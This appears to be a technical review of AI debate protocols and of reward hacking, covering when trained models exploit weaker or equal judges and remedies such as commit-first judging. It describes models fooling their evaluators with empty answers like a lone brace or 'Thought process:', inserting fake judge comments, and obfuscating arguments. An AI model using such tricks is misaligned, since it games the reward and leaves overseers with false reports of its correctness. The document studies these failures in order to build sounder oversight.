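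Exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim fails because F is false. If A is false, the first claim fails. The proposer can split each claim again in a similar way. Each level doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a critic who guesses has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, since honest arguments may also have many steps that all need to be right. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the proposer says each step is very probably correct, and the critic says there must be a mistake somewhere. An honest critic may have good reasons for its suspicion, such as experience with similar problems, but no way to convey them to the judge.

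Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when the players have limited computing power, debate can establish only what they could have written out in full for the judge to check. This shrinks the set of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, a class much like NP in which the checker may use random numbers. The critic loses even though it is as capable as the proposer, because hiding an error can be much easier than finding one. Making both players more capable won't necessarily change that.

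### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the proposer write out every step of its computation, including those that call for human judgment. The critic names one step, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can find an error by repeating the computation, so it never has to solve a harder problem than the original task.

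In one theorem about debate, a task takes computing time T, and the honest player needs only slightly more, on the order of T log T. The honest player wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however large T becomes. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which questions go to a separate copy of a player that can't see the rest of the debate. Lying is harder because the copies have to give consistent answers.

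People don't always agree, so a second theorem treats each human judgment as random. The proposer now gives the probability that a person would say yes at each step. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the proposer leaves out a study, estimating that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. The critic objects, so human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

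Because small errors in many judgments could add up, this theorem also requires that if no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgments then grows with K². For some tasks K is as large as T, and the method saves nothing unless K is well below the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the protocol's formulas require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, although a practical version might need far fewer. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that share.

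The theorems apply only if there is an argument made up of steps the judge could check and the proposer writes all of it out. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every piece of code works. The theorems also use the judge's verdict on a single step as the standard of truth, allowing for random disagreement but not for consistent mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate works when the judge is wrong about some set of questions, as a small judge model may well be.

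### Prover-estimator debate

A later protocol goes back to splitting claims but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the two players the prover and the estimator. A round works as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These also determine the probability that each subclaim is true.
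3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The next round splits that subclaim. After d levels of splitting, the judge checks a claim directly.

In each round the prover earns

reward = (1/ρ)ᵏ × s × (outcome − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim being debated, and s is +1 if the prover said p was too low and −1 if it said p was too high. The outcome is 1 or 0, drawn from the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims, except in the last round, when the judge supplies it. The estimator therefore loses if its probabilities are inconsistent and the prover can say in which direction. The round number k counts down to 0, so later rounds carry more weight. ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

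Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, all needed for the conclusion, and neither player knows which one is false. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the conclusion has no chance. If the prover argues that 90% is too low for one subclaim and has the judge check it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. The average gain is zero, so a flaw that nobody can find no longer helps the prover.

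An estimator could give the same reply to an honest argument with ten true steps. The prover would then gain only 0.1 by exposing any one of the probabilities, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and an argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. A conclusion drawn from many independent observations can be stable. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4.

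The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. This requires a stable argument, and the prover must know the answer to every subclaim it raises.
- For any prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The margin η can be as small as desired, but a smaller margin takes a larger estimator.

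A prover that is wrong more often therefore receives a smaller reward. The second part doesn't require stability, so the estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward even when the argument is unstable. However, the protocol also rejects true answers when the prover has only unstable arguments for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

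Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with qᵈ if the critic picks subclaims at random, where d is the number of levels and q is the number of subclaims per claim. With d = 5, q = 10 and ρ = 4, that is about 1,000 debates instead of 100,000. But the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q = 10, so in practice each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

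The proof also constructs the estimator using a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not whether training would find one. The current theorem comes from a July 2026 revision, in which three of the paper's authors corrected an error in the original by redefining stability.

### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Two much more capable commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims by majority vote over repeated checks.

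The estimator trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (0 or 1). The prover trained with GRPO in every fifth iteration, for up to 100 iterations in all. This kind of schedule follows from the theory, because the estimator should have time to respond to each change in the prover.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou trace the failure to four assumptions in the theory.

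| Assumption | What they measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Brier score | Large swings and no consistent improvement |
| Claims split in a stable way | Whether subclaims stayed related to the claims above them | Subclaims drifted off the point |
| Each player adapts to the other | The prover's reward and its distance from the starting model | Reward near zero or negative, and almost no change in the prover |
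| The judge is reliable on final subclaims | Agreement across repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

They argue that the mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn is structural rather than a matter of scale. The experiment is too limited to establish this. They list small models and shallow debates among its limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with one another, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage. Players this weak don't meet the theorem's conditions, so their failure doesn't contradict it.

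The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments or a judge weaker than the players. The prover hardly changed during training, so the results can't show whether a prover that did learn would exploit the estimator. They do reveal a practical obstacle, because the prover's reward is informative only if the estimator is already well calibrated, and training on labeled subclaims failed to calibrate it well. Guan and Hou suggest checking the judge's labels, then training the estimator separately until it is calibrated, and only then training the two players together. Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer and critic in a simpler exchange with no tree of subclaims, so the prover-estimator theorems don't apply to their results.

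## The case that a weaker judge is bound to be exploited

Pessimists argue that debate and other protections only postpone the problem, because training keeps searching for whatever the judge rewards. Their argument combines three claims:

1. Every judge makes some errors that favor wrong answers.
2. Enough optimization will find those errors.
3. A more capable player finds more of them, so that past some capability gap they outweigh what the judge gets right.

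Hardly anyone disputes that judges make such errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that rewards learned from data are "almost certainly hackable". Wang's account of the judge relies on the same claim, and supporters of debate add a critic because they accept it.

In their August 2026 post, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it. In every setup they tried, a single player trained on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. In the main experiment, the player began inserting comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

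Their hypothesis doesn't depend on a capability gap between the player and the judge. If optimization defeats even a judge that is more intelligent than the player, the judge's weakness can't be the whole cause. Only the claim about more capable players gives a reason to worry about weaker judges in particular. The DeepMind paper includes a mild version of that claim, that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the player. The player did exploit the judge faster when the experimenters prevented the judge from reasoning at length. But this both widened the gap and made the judge more error-prone, so the result can't show which of the two caused the faster exploitation. Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture the strong version, with a threshold, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

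### One bad answer in a thousand

Best-of-n shows how a rare error can come to matter. Suppose a player answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the judge scores every correct answer above nearly every wrong one. The exception is a kind of wrong answer that the player produces once in 1,000 samples and that outscores every correct answer. Best-of-n picks such an answer whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability

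1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Now add a critic that exposes 99% of these answers, so that only one sample in 100,000 still fools the judge.

| Answers sampled (n) | Picks the high-scoring wrong answer | Picks a correct answer | Picks the high-scoring wrong answer, with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1% | 5% |
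| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 63% |

This judge looks excellent by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.998. With ten samples it raises accuracy from 40% to 98%, but with 5,000 the chosen answer is almost always wrong. The critic lets the system withstand 100 times as many samples, but it fails in the same way at 100,000 samples.

In this example, accuracy peaks at 98.6% with 12 samples and then falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under some technical assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often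 one that the judge has overrated, and more samples give the judge more chances to overrate one.

Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it also allows steady improvement, which would occur if the judge gave no errors high scores. The turning point is a number of samples, not a difference in ability between player and judge. The player's ability matters only through how often it produces correct answers and errors that outscore them.

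### Which errors a player finds

The argument that exploitation is unavoidable holds only if the judge stays fixed, some errors score above correct answers, and the player reaches those errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied when a player reaches them. They trained a player with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems against seven judges, each of which compared the player's answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tracked 14 such patterns.

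Lyu and colleagues reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if the player writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore gave each pattern a score, measured before training begins:

exposure = 256 × (share of the player's answers that fit the pattern) × (judge's false positive rate on it)

The player samples 256 answers in each training step, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step.

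On its own, the player hardly ever wrote any of these patterns. In a run against a judge known to be vulnerable, 5 of its 76,800 samples fit one of them, and it never learned to exploit the judge. To study exploitation, Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the player on examples of the patterns. After that, exploitation occurred in 12 of 33 runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

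In one pair of runs, for example, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the lone brace 69% of the time, but the player wrote the brace several times as often and learned to exploit it first. So a list of a judge's weaknesses doesn't show which ones a given player will exploit.

The player that never learned any of the patterns might have needed more training. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fit any of them. Even if a judge accepted all of these, the player would collect fewer than 0.03 rewards for them per step. In the main runs, a pattern took hold after the player had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it. At 0.03 per step, collecting 234 rewards would take about 8,000 steps, and these runs lasted 300. The result shows that a player can go a whole training run without learning to use a loophole, but it doesn't rule out that the player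 would learn to with more training.

The judge also has to accept a pattern more often than the average answer in its group, or GRPO won't reinforce it. In one run, Lyu and colleagues expected a pattern with a 30% acceptance rate to spread. It didn't, probably because the judge was already accepting 26% of the player's answers.

This explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems and 19% to 23% of answers to hard ones. An accepted trick on a hard problem was often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, similarly found that some models that never exploited the standard tasks did exploit harder variants.

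The claim that more capable players are worse for the judge is weaker because problem difficulty also matters. On a fixed set of problems, a more capable player solves more and so has less to gain from tricking the judge. Pessimists can answer that developers give more capable players harder problems, which restores the incentive. But the incentive then depends on how hard the problems are for the player, which need not grow with the player's lead over the judge.

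Larger size did not protect a judge in this study either. The smallest judge, xVerify, has half a billion parameters and specializes in comparing answers. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the player never exploited it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 70 times as many parameters, accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems. Accuracy on ordinary answers also did not predict which judges would be exploited. The player exploited a judge that was right about 97.9% of ordinary answers in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one that was right about 93.3% in only one of three.

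These tricks are crude, though, and simple rules can detect all of them. Lyu and colleagues trained only one small player, and they acknowledge that larger ones may find patterns outside their list. Pessimists worry most about subtle errors that a capable player can produce but a weaker judge can't recognize, and the study has no examples of those.

### Changing the judge

Developers can also repair a judge once they notice a loophole. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the exploited pattern blocked, the player exploited a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. This supports the pessimists, at least when the player can find several loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports more success with simple changes to the test environment, which cut the rate of exploitation by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, without making the models less successful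 at their tasks. But the benchmark measures models that have finished training, and further training in the repaired environment might have led them to new exploits.

Unlike a repair, a critic trained alongside the player can respond to new tricks as they appear. Kenton and colleagues regard debate as a possible example of the "something added" that their hypothesis allows for. They therefore hold that exploitation will happen if nothing opposes it, not that it is unavoidable under every form of training.

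### Why almost any flawed reward can mislead

Several formal results bear on the argument, but none proves that exploitation takes over once the capability gap passes some size. The most general result, by Skalse and colleagues, concerns any reward that differs from the true one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a player's probabilities for the next word. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its average reward from the judge. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ for which

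J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the judge ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point, but the reward ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this flawed reward is safe, because no plan can score higher than another while being worth less.

The safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 point and scores 0, while cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 on average and scores 0.5. The less valuable plan now gets the higher reward.

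Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Players have roughly this range of policies, because they choose words at random and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps.

The simplest version of the proof uses a player that chooses at random, at the start, whether to follow the best policy or the worst one. (If the true reward and the judge's approval never disagree, the same policies are best and worst under both.) Suppose another policy has the same true reward as a mixture that picks the best policy 60% of the time, but the same approval as an 80% mixture. A 70% mixture then has a higher true reward than that policy but less approval. To rule this out, both measures must match every policy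 with the same mixture, which means that they rank all policies in the same order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reached the same conclusion by looking at small changes to a policy. If a small change raises one reward and lowers the other, the two rewards rank the old and new policies in opposite order. Avoiding this requires the direction that most improves approval to always be the one that most improves correctness.

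Exploitation is easier to avoid when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case some reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added a missing condition to that theorem to exclude an unusual case where the policies differ along only one dimension.

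None of this depends on how capable the judge is. A judge that errs on one question in a million is hackable, even if it is far more capable than the player. Skalse and colleagues also point out that their definition counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot whose reward gives it no credit for solving climate change, which it could in principle do. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

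*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly, as the player ending up with a lower true reward than it started with. Zhou's run wouldn't count, because only approval changed much, but Wang's runs in which accuracy fell would. In the best-of-n example, accuracy starts to decline after 12 samples but doesn't fall below its starting value of 40% until n reaches 916. The point at which exploitation begins therefore depends partly on the definition.

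### When more optimization still helps

A flawed reward doesn't have to become useless under heavy optimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then an answer that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 5 points better than average, and one that scores 20 points above average is 10 points better. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore keeps producing better answers on average, even though error accounts for about half of the margin above the average score.

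The result changes if X is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than extreme quality. Nearly every very high score then comes from an extreme error, so the answers with those scores are of about average quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that under such errors a player can get arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting model and becoming no better. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that exploitation will be prevented.

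They examined two reward models, and the scores mostly looked like those of a model without heavy-tailed errors. This is mildly reassuring, but the favorable theorem also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice, and that quality has no upper limit. A math answer can't be better than correct, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a judge that accepts or rejects such answers. The outcome for that judge depends on whether any wrong answers outrank the correct ones, as in the best-of-n example.

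### Judges no better than the model they mark

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, do compare the judge's ability with that of the model it marks. They consider a developer who wants to measure a model's accuracy, and who has many cheap verdicts from a judge and a few true labels. The developer can use the true labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

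gain ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A gain of 2 means that the developer needs half as many true labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5. This limits the gain to at most 2, however many verdicts the developer collects.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, ρ is the Matthews coefficient, so the theorem caps it at about 0.71. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 85 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, but only half of the 10 answers it rejects are wrong. Its Matthews coefficient is 0.44, so with its verdicts added, 100 true labels are worth about 125.

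The cap changes gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the limit on the gain is

2 / ε

The limit on the gain is 2 when the model and the judge make equally many mistakes, 4 when the judge makes half as many, and 20 when it makes a tenth as many, so it doesn't change abruptly when the model overtakes the judge. In tests on two benchmarks, the gain usually stayed below 2 even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. The theorem applies to measuring a finished model, not to training one. Dorner and colleagues note that the gain can exceed the limit when judging is much easier than the task itself, as supporters of a weaker judge hope it is.

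Another result in the same paper does contain a turning point at the judge's own level, beyond which every improvement lowers a player's score. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and marks an answer correct only if it matches the judge's own. A copy of the judge scores 100. A player that is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong. A better player, right on the same 80 and 15 more, scores 85.

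Of these proofs, this one comes closest to the threshold that pessimists describe, but its conditions are narrow. The questions must have two possible answers, the judge must mark by comparing answers with its own, and the player must be right on every question the judge gets right. When Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using Llama-3 70B's answers, the order was badly scrambled but not reversed. A judge that reads a solution can also recognize a correct answer it would not have found. Even without a critic, the player that Kenton and colleagues trained reached 72.6% on held-out problems, about 6 points above its judge's own solve rate, before its accuracy fell.

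### A conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang adapt an economic theory about employees who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. In their model, the evaluation covers only some of an answer's qualities, and the agent has limited effort to divide among all of them. They prove that if the reward influences the agent at all, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation ignores, so the outcome is worse than the best possible one.

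The loss can be modest. Suppose correctness and clarity matter equally, the judge scores only correctness, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives equal weight to the judge's reward and to what the developer wants, it spends 80% of its effort on correctness instead of 50%, and the total value is about 5% below the best possible. Doubling the effort budget raises the total value by 41% and leaves the percentage shortfall unchanged. In this example, a more capable agent produces better outcomes as long as the evaluation still covers the same qualities.

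Wang and Huang also proved that coverage shrinks as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools have at least 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The decline is gradual and depends on the number of tools, not on how the judge's ability compares with the agent's.

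They reject the suggestion that a single overall score could solve this, arguing that one number covers only one dimension of quality. That reply is unconvincing because, in their model, a single score causes no distortion if it weights every quality correctly. The difficulty is finding the right weights, and a more capable judge might do that better.

The threshold comes from Wang and Huang's further conjecture that an agent can also spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, for example with obfuscated arguments. When the budget is small, the agent gains more by spending it on the work itself. As the budget grows, each extra unit spent on the work adds less, and at some level B* the agent starts to gain more by spending the next unit on undermining the evaluation. Wang and Huang suggest that beyond B*, greater capability could make outcomes worse for the developer.

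Wang and Huang say they have not proved this conjecture. It assumes that the evaluation's coverage stays the same or shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. Their argument that B* exists also depends on a condition they have not verified in general. Even if they are right, B* is the level of agent ability at which undermining a fixed evaluation starts to benefit the agent, which could be well before the undermining does more harm than the added capability does good. A better judge would presumably raise B*, but the model has no term for the judge's ability, so it can't predict how large a gap between agent and judge would be safe. The fitted Elo curves include both abilities, and in them the overseer's chance of winning falls smoothly as its opponent's lead in ability grows.

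## The case that the judge's own errors matter more than the gap

The main evidence that the judge's own errors matter more than the gap is Zhou's experiment, in which a player exploited a judge that was the same model as itself, so there was no capability gap between them. The proposed explanation is that a judge with no reference answer rates how plausible an answer looks, and training makes the player produce more wrong answers that look plausible.

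### A model that judges itself

Zhou mostly used the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and took math problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then scored them itself. Zhou then paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected, and used a training algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the accepted answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. A separate program compared final answers with the known solutions, but Zhou didn't give its results to the judge or use them in training.

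With the player's written reasoning switched off, the judge's approval rate on the 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The judge's false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 in the run with the most detailed results. The wrong answers the judge approved after training were shorter on average than those it approved before, so the player hadn't simply learned to pad its work.

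To test whether the judge's reward caused the rise, Zhou repeated the training with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the difference between approval and accuracy moved by less than 0.01. With the judge's reward, approval rose by 0.14 in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward was the cause. But even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only 0.03, so this recipe could teach the player little. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore weak evidence that the judge's errors held the player back.

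Exploitation did not happen every time. With Gemma-3-12B as both player and judge, approval rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. All five runs used the same models, so neither the gap nor the judge's initial errors can explain why the results differed. The difference presumably came from chance in sampling and training.

Zhou proposes a risk score to predict how far approval will exceed accuracy, calculated by multiplying the judge's false positive rate before training by the player's share of wrong answers. The score works in some comparisons, such as one in which a Llama model that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers showed a weaker effect than the Qwen3 model. It works less well across the four sizes of Qwen3. The model with 8 billion parameters had the lowest score (0.44 × 0.68 = 0.30) but ended with the second-largest difference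 between approval and accuracy, 0.62. Its false positive rate rose from 0.44, the lowest of the four, to 0.93, which suggests that a judge's errors before training are an imperfect guide to the errors that training will produce.

### Whether other judges accept the same errors

If the player had learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge would catch its mistakes. Zhou had other models score the 4-billion-parameter player's answers from before and after training.

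| Judge | False positive rate, before → after | True positive rate minus false positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the player itself) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, including a judge three and a half times the player's size. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Larger judges in the Qwen3 family accepted fewer wrong answers, so size helped somewhat. The table also shows that these judges were lenient to begin with. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the wrong answers from a player that had never trained against any judge.

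The Llama judge differs from the others. Its false positive rate rose by only 9 points, and more than half of its decline came from rejecting correct answers it would previously have accepted. Wang also found that errors transferred only partially to a Llama judge, which sometimes accepted those that players learned against Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters but rarely accepted those learned against the weakest Qwen judge.

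However, the judge's errors also depend on the player. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models mark one another's solutions without training any of them. On math problems that every player got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger player. Weak players often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect, while strong players carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution.

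The judge's error rate depends on the player, which complicates the case that the judge's errors matter more than the gap. The same judge had a false positive rate of 0.32 with one player and 0.83 with another, a larger difference than self-play produced in any row of the table. Even if players exploit the judge's errors, a more capable player may start with more wrong answers of the kind the judge accepts.

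### How far approval can exceed accuracy

A more capable player also makes fewer mistakes on a given set of problems, which limits how far approval can exceed accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the earlier formula for approval gives the exact relation, with TPR for the judge's true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

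The first term on the right is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The difference is largest when the judge accepts everything, and it then equals the share of wrong answers, 1 − accuracy.

Before training, for example, the 4-billion-parameter player had an accuracy of 0.209, and its judge had a TPR of 0.964 and an FPR of 0.651. The formula gives 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507, which matches the measured approval of 0.716 minus the accuracy. Zhou compared the limit with the results after training in four settings.

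| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit (1 − accuracy) | Approval minus accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

With reasoning off, the players came within about a tenth of the limit. With reasoning on, the result was about half the limit, and the judge approved slightly fewer TruthfulQA answers than were correct.

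Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but arithmetic guarantees it if accuracy and approval are measured at the same moment. An experiment could refute the claim that accuracy before training sets the limit for the whole run. That claim holds only if accuracy doesn't fall. In Wang's run where accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09, the limit at the start was 0.67, but approval ended about 0.91 above accuracy.

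The limit depends only on how often the player is wrong, and contains no term for the judge's ability or for the gap.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to work out the answer for itself, a possible remedy if it goes wrong by rating plausibility, achieved little. When Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem independently and to reject answers when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained player's wrong answers, compared with about 89% under the ordinary instructions.

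Commit-first judging worked far better. The judge must write down its own final answer before comparing it with the player's, and it accepts the player's answer only if the two match. The player's answer can stay in view. On the same 128 test problems, the false positive rate fell to 0.012. A Llama judge reached 0.035 with the same method. When the Qwen judge solved the problems without seeing the player's answers, its false positive rate on the full test set was also about 0.01, and it accepted 97% of the correct answers.

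A short argument explains the low rate. Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the player's. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, and to do that it must at least have failed the problem. So

FPR ≤ 1 − s

where s is the share of problems that the judge solves, counting only problems that the player got wrong. The Qwen judge solved 93%, for a limit of 0.07. The measured rate was lower because two models that both fail a problem often give different wrong answers. Here about one in six of the judge's failures must have matched the player's. The limit also shows what went wrong with the instruction to solve independently. A rate of 0.719 is ten times the limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently and then comparing, and the player's answer must have influenced it.

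Commit-first judging seems to be rare in practice. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 settings for tasks with a definite answer used the method. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the player's answer already visible, similar to the instruction that had achieved little.

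Zhou also used the independent judge as the reward in training. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which removed the false reward, but the player's accuracy at math stayed flat.

Some of the improvement may come from changes other than the order of the steps. A matching rule replaces the judge's judgment, so a judge that has found the right answer can no longer accept a wrong one. The judge may also get more tokens for reasoning. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its reply, and the instructions listed the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved each problem first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. A fair test of commitment alone would give both judges the same token limit.

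### When the player is ahead of the judge

In these tests, the judge solved 93% of the problems with its reasoning switched on, while the player solved about 21% with its reasoning off. The remedy therefore worked in a setting where the judge was far stronger than the player and could have solved nearly all the problems itself.

The limit on false positives weakens quickly once the player is ahead, because s covers only the problems the player got wrong, which a weaker judge is likely to get wrong too. In the invented example below, a player solves 80 out of 100 problems, and each row pairs it with a different commit-first judge. The weaker model in each pair solves only problems that the stronger one also solves. When both fail, they give the same wrong answer 40% of the time.

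| Problems the judge solves | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Limit on false positive rate | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 80 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 80 | 8 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 60 | 8 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 30 | 8 | 1 | −0.02 |

Once the judge is no better than the player, the limit on its false positive rate is 1, which rules nothing out. For the judge that solves 80 problems, a limit based on its overall solve rate would be 0.20, but its actual false positive rate is 0.40. Judges that solve fewer problems accept the same number of errors but do further damage by rejecting correct answers. The judge that solves 30 problems rejects 50 correct answers, and its verdicts have essentially no correlation with the truth.

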